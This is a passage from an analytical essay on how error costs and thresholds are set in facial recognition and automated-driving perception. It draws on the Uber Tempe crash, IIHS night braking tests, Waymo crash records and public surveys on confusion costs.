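A threshold of 0.80 for white people and 0.85 for the other groups would give every group a false positive rate below 1% and recall of at least 96.8%. A single threshold of 0.80 gives much higher false positive rates for Asian and Black people, while one of 0.85 misses more white suspects.

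The case for separate thresholds is clearest for women. In 1,000 searches for white women and 1,000 for Black women, with half of each group in the database, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 would find 9 more of the white women and produce at most one extra false match. It would find 7 more of the Black women, but 43 or 44 more searches would return an innocent person. A force could therefore accept the lower threshold for white women and reject it for Black women without being inconsistent.

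Separate thresholds would also be easier to apply here than in a car, because custody records already include a person's sex and ethnicity, and an operator has time to check them.

But police would then be applying different standards of resemblance to people because of their race, which would probably lead to a challenge under equality law. Some people would find this insulting even if it protected them. Defenders could reply that a single threshold already treats people differently, because the score does not mean the same thing for every group. That reply is somewhat persuasive, but police would need to know what the score means for each group, and the available evidence is thin.

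The categories in the table are too coarse. At a threshold of 0.80, Black men already have a false positive rate of only 0.4%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 for all Black people would cut recall for Black men from 98.9% to 95.3%, to solve a problem that mainly affects Black women. Separating three ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands would require 24 thresholds, and the test had an average of fewer than 17 volunteers for each combination. The test also had 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity, for whom the laboratory published no separate rates.

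Police would also have to decide which rate to equalise. At a threshold of 0.90, the false positive rate is zero for everyone, but the software finds 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. Lowering the threshold for Black people would bring the share found closer to that of the other groups, at the risk of more false matches. Whether this would benefit Black people depends partly on whether the police are looking for a suspect or a missing child. The pattern can also differ between products. Essex Police (2026) cite two studies of their live cameras in which the software was better at recognising Black men than any other group, though only one study found the difference statistically significant.

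Even equal false positive rates would not give people in the database equal protection. Suppose the rate is 1% for two groups, and each false match names one person from the same group as the person police are looking for. Police run 1,000 searches for unknown people from the larger group, which has a million people in the database, and 200 for people from the smaller group, which has 50,000. That produces 10 false matches in the larger group and 2 in the smaller. Each person's risk is therefore one in 100,000 in the larger group and one in 25,000 in the smaller, which is four times as high. The laboratory likewise found that the choice of probe images can affect the balance of false matches more than bias in the algorithm does. Changing the threshold cannot correct for whom the police search for or have arrested in the past.

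A better algorithm avoids many of these difficulties. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reported that the planned replacement, made by Idemia, found every correct match and made no false ones for any group across a range of thresholds. Within that range, separate thresholds would serve no purpose, at least for photographs as good as those in the test. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests allows police to consider changing the national settings later as "a matter of operational policy". If poor pictures produce too few leads, forces could again ask for a lower threshold.

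## When does a detection error lead to injury?

A detection error causes harm only if, for example, officers act on a false match or a car fails to stop for a pedestrian its software missed. A car maker could therefore object that miss rates measured on single images prove little, because the whole vehicle has to be safe, not just its camera software. Chan and colleagues, who studied only camera segmentation, concede part of this, noting that real vehicles also have radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors that can make up for each other's errors. They did not try to estimate how a different cost matrix would change such a car's behaviour.

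A miss rate differs from an injury rate, and the size of the difference depends on what happens in the few seconds between the miss and the point where the car can no longer stop.

### From a missed person to a collision

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. The car needs 22 metres to stop, according to Feifel and colleagues' formula, which leaves 18 metres, or a little over two seconds, to detect the pedestrian. A camera that takes ten images a second gives the detector about 20 chances. At 50 km/h the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 44 metres, so the car cannot stop in time however good its detector is.

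During those two seconds, tracking software links detections from one image to the next, so the car can keep track of a person even if the detector misses them once. Radar and lidar add measurements. The planner then predicts where the person is going and whether the car's path will cross theirs. Any of these steps can make up for a missed detection, but an error in any of them can also stop a correct detection from preventing a collision.

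Taking repeated images greatly reduces the chance of missing a person in all of them if the errors are independent, meaning that a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. With a miss rate of 20% per image, the chance of missing somebody five times in a row is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000.

Now suppose the same 20% is an average over two groups of pedestrians. Of every 100 pedestrians, 80 are easy to see, and the detector misses them in 5% of images. The other 20 wear dark coats on an unlit street, and it misses them in 80%. The average is still 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%, but the share of pedestrians whom the detector misses in every image falls much more slowly as the number of images grows.

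| Images in a row | Same risk for everyone | 20 of 100 people hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.1% |
| 20 | practically zero | 0.2% |

Even the last column is optimistic, because it assumes that errors on the same person are independent. If the network cannot tell a particular coat from asphalt, it may miss that person in all 20 images, since clothing and darkness rarely change within two seconds. A child does look bigger as the car approaches, but by then the car has less room to stop. Errors can also be correlated across sensors. A camera that misses 20% of people and a lidar that misses 10% would together miss only 2% if their errors were independent, but the combined rate is probably higher because small children are hard for both to detect.

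The tracking software also needs a rule for how many detections confirm that an object is real. Suppose a shadow looks like a person in 10% of images. A car that braked at any detection would have a 41% chance of braking for that shadow within five images. Requiring detections in three of the five images cuts this to under 1%. But it also raises the chance of failing to confirm one of the people in dark coats from 33% to 94%. For the people who are easy to see, that chance rises from almost zero to about 0.1%. The rule acts as a confidence threshold, but someone who examined only the vision network would not find it.

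### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with an operator behind the wheel. The road was dry and had street lights, but no crosswalk at that point. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and published a second-by-second account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

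The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). But the software then failed to classify her consistently.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
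| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal and was treated as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects and did not predict that any of them would cross.

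The label "pedestrian" would not have solved this at once, because the designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could predict such a crossing only after it had continuously tracked someone as a pedestrian. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people to cross mid-block.

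The crash also shows how hard it is to fill in a cost matrix without knowing how the planner works. In Tempe, confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist mattered because the planner predicted that a bicycle would keep to its lane. Someone who didn't know this might have rated the error almost harmless.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her. Uber told investigators that it had introduced this delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. In that case the system was designed to sound a warning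 and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The loss of tracking history probably did more damage than the delay, which attracts attention because it so plainly accepts more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, and it was that far from the pedestrian about 2.2 seconds before impact. If it had braked as hard as those limits allowed from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have been going at over 30 mph when it reached her, because the braking would have built up too slowly. With the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, its speed would have been a little over 20 mph, which might have made her injuries much less severe.

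Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car, though the report does not attribute these to needless braking. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development. But the safety of the delay depended on the operator, who was supposed to respond during it. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one.

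The investigators named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian crossing while impaired, and Arizona's weak supervision.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre, Thatcham, got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

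After the crash, Uber fixed both technical problems by keeping the tracking history when an object's class changed and allowing for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is little evidence of what would have happened at 45 mph.

### Braking tests on cars people can buy

Automatic emergency braking is now common in ordinary cars as a backup for a human driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found that systems with pedestrian detection reduce pedestrian crash rates by 27%. The effect is negligible on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

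Pedestrian autobrake performance in the dark varies widely, even within one brand. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a night-time test, it rated the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E "superior" and the 2022 Ford Explorer only "basic" (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*).

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether pedestrians could help by making themselves easier to see. They drove three 2023 car models at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night, varying the street lighting. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips on the joints and limbs, which help human drivers recognise a moving person.

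| Model | Trials | Ended in a collision | Average reduction in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

The Mazda hit the mannequin slightly more often than the Honda but braked more, so judging injuries by the number of collisions alone would wrongly favour the Honda.

The Honda did not slow down in any trial with the reflective jacket or the strips, at any level of lighting. It slowed for black or white clothing when there was street lighting. The Mazda never responded to the strips either, although it braked for the same black clothes without them. It did better with the jacket, slowing by 53% to 62%. The Subaru stopped in time in every trial but one.

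The Honda's failures are a real example of errors that persist. Its camera must have recorded many images of the mannequin on each approach, and the researchers repeated the approaches, but the extra images and attempts made no difference. A second type of sensor did not guarantee a response either. All three systems used cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the two cars that did not respond to the strips had both.

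Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the human outline into separate pieces. This would be alarming for road workers, who wear strips to be seen, though usually on bright fluorescent material that the study did not test. Kidd and Spivey also suspect that standardised test mannequins encourage manufacturers to design for the mannequin. The study covered three car models at one speed, with no child-sized figure, and does not show how common the problem is. But it does show that clothing meant to make pedestrians easier for people to see can make them harder for a car to detect.

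### What the crash records of driverless cars show

The most direct answer to the car maker's objection comes from fleet records, which count injuries caused by the whole system. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports six crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93% fewer than the 81 expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. In September, Waymo (2026) gave the same percentage for 270 million miles.

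Six is a small number, so chance could have affected it. The usual 95% range for a count of six runs from about 2 to 13, and even 13 would be 84% below the benchmark. The benchmark is adjusted upward because police records leave out an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the expected number would be about 55 and the reduction would be 89%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

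Waymo did the analysis itself, although operators must report such crashes to the federal regulator and Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. An independent IIHS study of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These figures include all crashes, not only those with pedestrians. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reported that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. The comparison is also limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

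For Waymo's cars, injury crashes in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another were 48% below the human benchmark, a smaller reduction than for pedestrians. If Waymo protected pedestrians by braking for shadows, other drivers would run into the back of its cars more often. The 48% reduction gives no sign that pedestrians' safety came at the expense of people in other cars.

A fleet with a good safety record can still hit people. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five queuing vehicles and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in the opposite direction. Waymo says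 the car detected her and braked to below 6 mph before the impact. She reported minor injuries. It was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported that Waymo maintained the car had performed as planned. That may be true, but it puts the plan in question rather than the detector, since no camera can see a child behind an SUV. When NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation, it noted that the speed limit was 25 mph but the collision happened about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15-mph zone, with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

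Suppose a child appears six metres ahead of a car that takes 0.4 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car were travelling at 17 mph, it would hit the child at about 9 mph, while at 12 mph it would stop with almost two metres to spare. Whoever chose how fast the car should pass a queue of parents' cars was weighing children's safety against passengers' time more directly than anyone setting a confidence threshold does. The investigators have not yet determined the cause of the collision.

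A vehicle can also put children at risk without hitting them. In November 2026, the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations of school bus safety rules, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### Can crash records reveal a gap between groups?

In laboratory tests, detectors miss children more often than adults, but Waymo's main tables do not show whether driverless cars also injure children more often than human drivers do. The tables divide crashes by city and by type, with separate rows for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but they do not separate children from adults or wheelchair users from people on foot.

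Adding those rows would not help much yet. If one in ten injured pedestrians were a child, the expected number of children hurt in six crashes would be 0.6. At that rate, the fleet would have to drive about 3.7 billion miles to reach an expected ten crashes that injured a child. The published figures would look the same even if the car, relative to human drivers, were twice as dangerous to children as to adults.

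The overall reduction limits the absolute amount of harm, because six crashes are too few to include dozens of injured children, but it does not show that the benefit is evenly spread. Companies could learn more from near misses, for example by comparing how late a car starts braking for a child and for an adult who step out at the same distance. Near misses are far more common than injuries, and the cars' sensors already record the data needed to count them.

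### When nothing in the system has to say "person"

Uber's software labelled each object, so investigators could list its mistakes. A system trained end to end learns to turn sensor data directly into driving and may never produce such labels. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) discusses the British company Wayve, which develops such systems. The paper presents Wayve's Gaia technology as learning to drive this way, but the technical details it gives are of GAIA-1, a model that predicts the next images in a sequence and turns them into video. Wayve trained GAIA-1 on 4,700 hours of driving in London.

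A network that learns how hard to brake by copying human drivers uses no class labels, so there is no penalty to set for confusing one class with another. But the trade-off between failing to brake for a person and braking unnecessarily remains. Suppose the training data includes 100 scenes recorded at dusk that look identical to the camera, and 20 of them contain a person. The drivers, who could see better than the camera, braked at 6 m/s² in those 20 scenes and not at all in the other 80.

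If the training loss is the squared difference between the network's braking and the driver's, the best output is the average, 1.2 m/s². That is too weak to save the pedestrian and still annoys the passengers when there is none. If the loss is the plain difference, regardless of sign, the best output is the middle value, which is no braking at all. Now suppose the designers count each unit of missing braking five times and each unit of excess braking once. For an output b between 0 and 6, the expected loss is

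0.2 × 5 × (6 − b) + 0.8 × 1 × b = 6 − 0.2b

This is smallest at b = 6, so the network brakes fully, as it would whenever more than one in six such scenes contained a person. Misclassification penalties of 5 and 1 produce the same threshold in an ordinary detector. The designers have made the same judgement, but in the training loss, where an outsider is less likely to look for it.

A network can avoid averaging by predicting several manoeuvres and a probability for each. But if the system then picks the most probable manoeuvre, it is still applying the usual decision rule, and the car drives on when there is probably nobody there.

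The choice of driving data matters at least as much. A network that copies human drivers also copies their tendency to overlook some people and not give way to others. Ordinary driving data contains very few children running out from between parked cars, so developers have to decide how many such scenes to seek out or simulate. Gros and colleagues point out that developers can use explicit goals to guide this selection, for instance by including more school zones and crosswalks if pedestrian safety has priority.

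They doubt that this is enough. In their view, a network without explicit ethical goals may put efficiency or convenience ahead of safety without anyone deciding that it should, and its decisions are hard to explain or correct. They favour a hybrid in which learned components work under goals that people have written down.

The Tempe crash can be used to argue both for and against hand-written rules. Uber's software followed its written rules, and this contributed to a death. An end-to-end network need not discard a pedestrian's past positions when the label changes, or reduce a 20% chance of a person to the label "road". But engineers could find Uber's faulty rules, rewrite them and explain the change to investigators within nine months. To fix an end-to-end network, they would have to retrain it and then test whether the behaviour had gone.

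Outside researchers can run such tests without knowing how a car's software works. The IIHS researchers did this when they found that the Honda drove into a mannequin in a reflective jacket. They could run the same trial with a child-sized mannequin or one in a wheelchair, even on a car whose software has no class called "person".

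## Who should decide how bad each mistake is?

Outside testers can show that a car fails to brake for a mannequin in a reflective jacket, but they can't determine by testing how many needless stops would be worth accepting to fix that. In the example of the grey patch at dusk, a miss counts as five false alarms only because an imaginary car maker chose that ratio. A real car maker needs a source for its confusion costs, and Chan and colleagues tried asking the public.

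### A survey of 520 people

Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people gave 5,045 answers in an online survey. Each question showed a street scene from Cityscapes with one thing highlighted, such as a pedestrian, and asked how severe the mistake would be if the software took that thing for something else. The researchers used six classes: drivable ground, non-drivable ground, static objects, traffic information such as signs, humans, and "dynamic" things such as vehicles.

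Participants set a slider for each of the five wrong classes, with seven steps from 1, 10 and 100 up to a million. A 1 meant the mistake was no worse than confusing a car with a bus, and a million meant it was fatal. The researchers chose such a steep scale because, in their earlier experiments, the network's labels had changed gradually only when the penalties for mistakes differed by factors of this size.

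Each survey participant was randomly assigned to answer either as a passenger in the self-driving car or as a road user outside it. The two groups differed clearly on the cost of mistaking a human for drivable ground. Road users outside the car put it at 10^5.51 (about 324,000), and passengers at 10^4.74 (about 55,000). Women put it at 10^5.65 (about 447,000) and men at 10^4.60 (about 40,000), an even larger gap.

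To check whether chance could explain such differences, the researchers divided the variation between two groups by the variation within them. They then shuffled the group labels a million times and counted how often the random groups differed more than the real ones. They did so in 0.52% of the shuffles for passengers and outside road users, and never for women and men. The result for passengers and outside road users may be weaker than it looks, because the researchers seem to have shuffled individual answers instead of keeping each person's answers together. Each person gave about ten answers, which probably resembled one another, so shuffling them separately makes large differences between random groups look rarer than they are.

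Chan and colleagues then applied each group's average costs to the probabilities from a DeepLabv3+ network on 500 Cityscapes images. They counted the people within braking distance, which they took to be 46.5 metres at 50 km/h and 20.6 metres at 30 km/h. They treated a person as missed unless the system labelled more than half of that person's pixels as human.

| Costs set by | Missed within 46.5 m | Missed within 20.6 m | Human recall | Human precision |
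|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 534 | 77 | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| Outside road users | 607 | 82 | 93.7% | 86.2% |
| Women | 599 | 81 | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Men | 550 | 79 | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Equal costs | 745 | 90 | 91.8% | 88.2% |

Within the longer distance, the equal-cost rule missed 745 people, 211 more than the rule that used the passengers' costs. Within the shorter distance, it missed 13 more. It is uncertain what share of the longer-distance group the 211 people represent, because the preprint gives a total of 2,394 people, but its percentages, such as 18.9% for the 745 missed, fit a total of about 3,950.

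Using any group's costs lowered precision for humans by two or three points, a drop that Chan and colleagues think could be acceptable. Precision fell further for the other classes, and with all participants' costs combined, average precision over all classes fell from 94.0% to 85.3%. How much that matters depends on which mistakes caused the drop, since labelling a wall as a sign is harmless but labelling clear road as a wall could stop the car.

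Whichever group set the costs, the system missed fewer people than it did with equal costs, the usual default. The groups' costs also differed much less from each other than from equal costs. By the researchers' measure, the participants' average costs differed from equal costs by 14.40 in total, while the two perspectives differed by 4.02 and the sexes by 3.69. Replacing equal costs therefore seems to matter more than which of these groups sets the new ones.

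### Why harsher ratings led to more misses

Outside road users rated missing a human on the road about six times as severe as passengers did, yet the system missed 73 more people when it used their ratings as costs. Using women's ratings also led to more misses than using men's. This happened because a cost-based rule depends only on the ratios between costs, and the groups that rated missing a human as more severe also rated wrongly reporting one as more severe.

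Suppose passengers rate the severity of missing a human at 55,000 and of mistaking road for a human at 1,000. With only these two classes, the system reports a human when the probability of one exceeds 1,000 / 56,000, or 1.8%. If outside road users rate the same mistakes at 324,000 and 10,000, the threshold rises to 10,000 / 334,000, or 3.0%. The false-alarm ratings are invented, but they show how a group can rate both mistakes as more severe and still get a system that is less likely to report a human.

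The "altruistic" matrix from the researchers' earlier experiment shows the same effect in the opposite direction. Its highest cost was 1,000, while the public's ran into the hundreds of thousands. It still made the system far more sensitive to people than the public's costs did, because it assigned almost no cost to most false reports of a person.

Some participants may have believed that braking for nothing is dangerous. But Chan and colleagues suspect that those who wanted a more cautious car did not foresee the effect of rating everything highly. The survey asked about a highlighted person in one picture and a highlighted piece of road in another, so participants never directly compared a missed person with a false alarm. The decision rule combined their separate answers.

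The 412 participants who rated the survey's difficulty gave it an average of 3.04 out of 5, or "challenging". One wrote that "grading from 1 to 10 would be easier", and another struggled to imagine what an AI would learn from each label. Some said they understood the task only after several questions, so their early answers may mean something different from their later ones. Participants answering as outside road users had the added difficulty of imagining themselves in the street, because they saw the same view from the car as everyone else.

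The researchers recommend showing participants the consequences of their ratings, for instance on a plan of the road that marks the people the car would fail to detect. A survey could even work out how bad people think each mistake is without asking them for a number. For example, it could offer three settings for a street with ten pedestrians. One misses four people and gives 1 false alarm, another misses two and gives 4, and the last misses one and gives 11. Somebody who picks the middle setting accepts three extra false alarms to find two more people, but refuses seven to find one more. For that person, a miss is as bad as somewhere between 1.5 and 7 false alarms, so the threshold should lie between 12.5% and 40%.

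### Is this a trolley problem?

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and somebody can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing confusion costs is somewhat similar, because any choice influences which accidents happen.

Many philosophers doubt that trolley problems have much to do with driverless cars. Krügel's (2024) dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, recounts Himmelreich's argument that such a dilemma arises only when a car cannot avoid a crash but still has enough control to choose whom to hit. These conditions rarely occur together. Davnall argues that emergency braking is always the best response to an unavoidable crash, so the car does not need to compare victims.

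Somebody has to choose a decision rule before a segmentation network can label any pixel. The car then applies that rule to every image, so confusion costs can't be dismissed as too rare to debate. Reasonable costs can also lead to different results. In the survey experiment, the number of missed people differed depending on which group had set the costs, although the labelled images looked much alike.

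A more serious objection is that people facing a trolley problem know what each choice will do, whereas drivers and engineers have to work with probabilities. Chan and colleagues concede that this applies to their survey too, since people find it hard to reason about uncertain outcomes. Confusion costs are easier to agree on in another respect, because someone dies whatever you choose in a trolley problem, while a car that mistakes a shadow for a person usually just stops unnecessarily. People who disagree about the trolley can still agree that a miss is worse than a false alarm and argue only about how much worse.

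The researchers distinguish two stages at which people can assess confusion costs. At stage 1, people assess the cost matrix itself, while its effects on anybody are only probabilities. At stage 2, they assess its effects in particular cases, such as a collision with a pedestrian whom the system would have detected under a different matrix. Someone who judges choices purely by their consequences needs to know the particular cases before judging the matrix, and can learn about them only by trying it out. Someone who thinks certain choices are wrong in themselves can judge the matrix without waiting for its results.

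The stages can lead to conflicting judgements. Suppose matrix A misses 100 people and matrix B misses 80, but five of those 80 are people whom A would have detected. B looks better as a policy, though a relative of one of the five could complain that the car maker had traded that person for others. The maker can reply that nobody knew beforehand who the five would be, and that B reduced the risk for everyone. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made a similar distinction when it rejected offsetting victims against each other but accepted general programming that reduces injuries. The maker's reply fails if all five use wheelchairs, because B would then have made the street safer for most people by making it more dangerous for a group that anyone could have identified in advance.

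### The Moral Machine and its critics

The largest attempt to ask the public about driverless cars used trolley problems. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected almost 40 million judgements from 233 countries and territories through a website. Participants saw 13 unavoidable crashes and chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve in each. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

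Worldwide, participants strongly preferred to save people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength between groups of countries. For instance, the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in one that included much of Central and South America.

Some of the other preferences would be hard to defend. The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* lists preferences for sparing executives over homeless people and the fit over the obese. The researchers cautioned against treating their results as a simple guide to what cars should do. They also acknowledged that cars cannot recognise people with the certainty the scenarios assumed.

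According to Krügel, Nyholm objects that surveys like MIT's Moral Machine collect choices without the arguments for them, and that opinions are likely to change once people have experience of driverless cars. The philosopher Etienne, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, adds that the voters were disproportionately tech-savvy and gave first reactions instead of considered judgements. Furey and Hill (2020) state their verdict in their title, *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*. In the conference talk *MIT's Moral Machine Experiment*, Zvolenszky (2025) regrets that the project drew attention away from how people should share responsibility for automated driving, including in partly automated cars.

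The wording and pictures also affect the answers. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, ran a similar survey with more realistic drawings and a "no preference" option, and gave some participants only 15 seconds to decide. They report that such changes led to different results. They think people will never agree on the right behaviour in these dilemmas, so researchers should ask which behaviour is unacceptable.

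The survey of confusion costs avoids some of these problems. Its questions covered mistakes that vision software really makes, and did not involve ranking executives above homeless people. But its participants were also volunteers, mostly without training, and its results do not include their reasons. It also had only one class for humans. A survey with separate classes for adults, children and wheelchair users could protect people whom detectors tend to miss, but it would also let the majority assign a low cost to mistakes about a minority. Chan and colleagues warn of this, and of organised groups deliberately distorting the results.

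None of this justifies ignoring the public. People who walk, cycle and drive bear the risks, so Krügel thinks they are entitled to a say in how cars distribute them. Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* argues for large online studies to supplement opinion polls and public consultations, so politicians would still have to decide how to use the answers. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a stricter proposal, in which policymakers would use lay preferences only alongside expert advice and after checking the preferences for bias and consistency, which would have revealed the problem with the ratios.

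### Passengers and people outside the car

Public opinion also depends on where people imagine themselves. Krügel describes six online studies from 2016 by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in which a car could save pedestrians only by sacrificing its passengers. Participants thought it more moral to sacrifice the passengers when this saved more people. They still thought so when they pictured themselves or a relative in the car, but their approval was much weaker. They were also much less willing to buy a car that would make this sacrifice. The researchers called this a social dilemma because people want others to use cars that minimise deaths but prefer to own one that protects its passengers.

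A manufacturer that accepts a bumpier ride to detect more pedestrians may lose customers to one that does not, and pedestrians have no say in which car those customers buy. This is an argument against letting users, or the manufacturers who compete for them, decide how bad each mistake is.

Users still have a claim to decide some things about their own safety. Chan and colleagues discuss the philosopher Jason Millar's tunnel problem, in which a child runs in front of a car at the entrance to a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or crash into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compares this with decisions at the end of life, where doctors need the patient's informed consent, and concludes that the engineer should not make such a personal choice for the passenger. The comparison supports letting a passenger volunteer to take a risk, but not letting one choose to hit the child,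 because a patient's consent covers only the patient's own treatment, and the child has agreed to nothing. A confidence threshold that each owner could adjust would also let owners make choices about the safety of people who have not consented.

The conflict may be milder for everyday risks than for staged dilemmas. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) ran a representative survey in Germany about ordinary driving manoeuvres and found that participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. Passengers also have little to gain from a car that overlooks people. In the survey of confusion costs, passengers' ratings led to the fewest misses, but this is weak evidence of what they wanted because of the effect of the ratios.

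A small increase in risk to a car's passengers can bring larger benefits to others. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares path-planning software that considers only the car's own risk with a version that considers the risk to all road users. The second version reduced the calculated risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.28%, while the car's own risk rose slightly. A maker that listened only to its passengers would have no reason to choose the second version.

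### Engineers, manufacturers, regulators and ethicists

Engineers have a strong practical claim to set the costs because they know how those costs affect a decision rule. The survey shows how easily someone without this knowledge can ask for one thing and get another. But understanding a cost matrix gives an engineer no more authority than a bus driver to decide how many needless stops a pedestrian's safety is worth. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may not listen to engineers who raise ethical concerns.

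Manufacturers can test a cost matrix in a complete car, where the planner may correct some of the vision software's mistakes. They also cannot avoid the decision, because companies have to program such choices in advance (Poszler, 2024, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*). The case against giving them the final word is that they have a commercial interest in pleasing passengers and that outsiders seldom see the numbers they choose.

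Regulators can impose the same requirement on every manufacturer, so that none loses customers by protecting pedestrians. They also act for people who will never buy the car. In 2016 the US road safety regulator wrote that programming may create "an implicit or inherent decision rule with significant ethical consequences" even if nobody intended one, and that manufacturers must work with regulators on such cases (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2017). But a regulator would struggle to prescribe a cost matrix, because the same matrix gives different results in different networks and the regulator depends on manufacturers for much of the evidence. It could more easily limit how many people a system may miss and how often the system may brake unnecessarily.

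Ethicists could spot assumptions that others have overlooked. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that a road user's exposure to risk should depend on how vulnerable they are and whether they chose the risk and consented to it. By these standards, a child on a crossing has a stronger claim to protection than a passenger who ordered a driverless taxi. The paper cites organ donation and limits on radiation exposure as cases where people have long had to share out benefits or risks without agreeing on a moral theory.

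That lack of agreement is the main objection to letting ethicists decide. *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing frameworks often rely on a single moral theory and lead to conflicting outcomes. A company could choose the ethicist whose theory suited its product. Ethicists are more useful as critics who have to give reasons that others can examine.

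### Dividing up the decision

The decision has several parts, so different candidates could decide different parts. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) lists reasons for a car to behave in one way or another and identifies who holds each one. Lawmakers want the car to obey traffic rules, its occupants want a comfortable ride, and other road users want it to be courteous and predictable. A survey of passengers alone would therefore leave out what matters to lawmakers and other road users.

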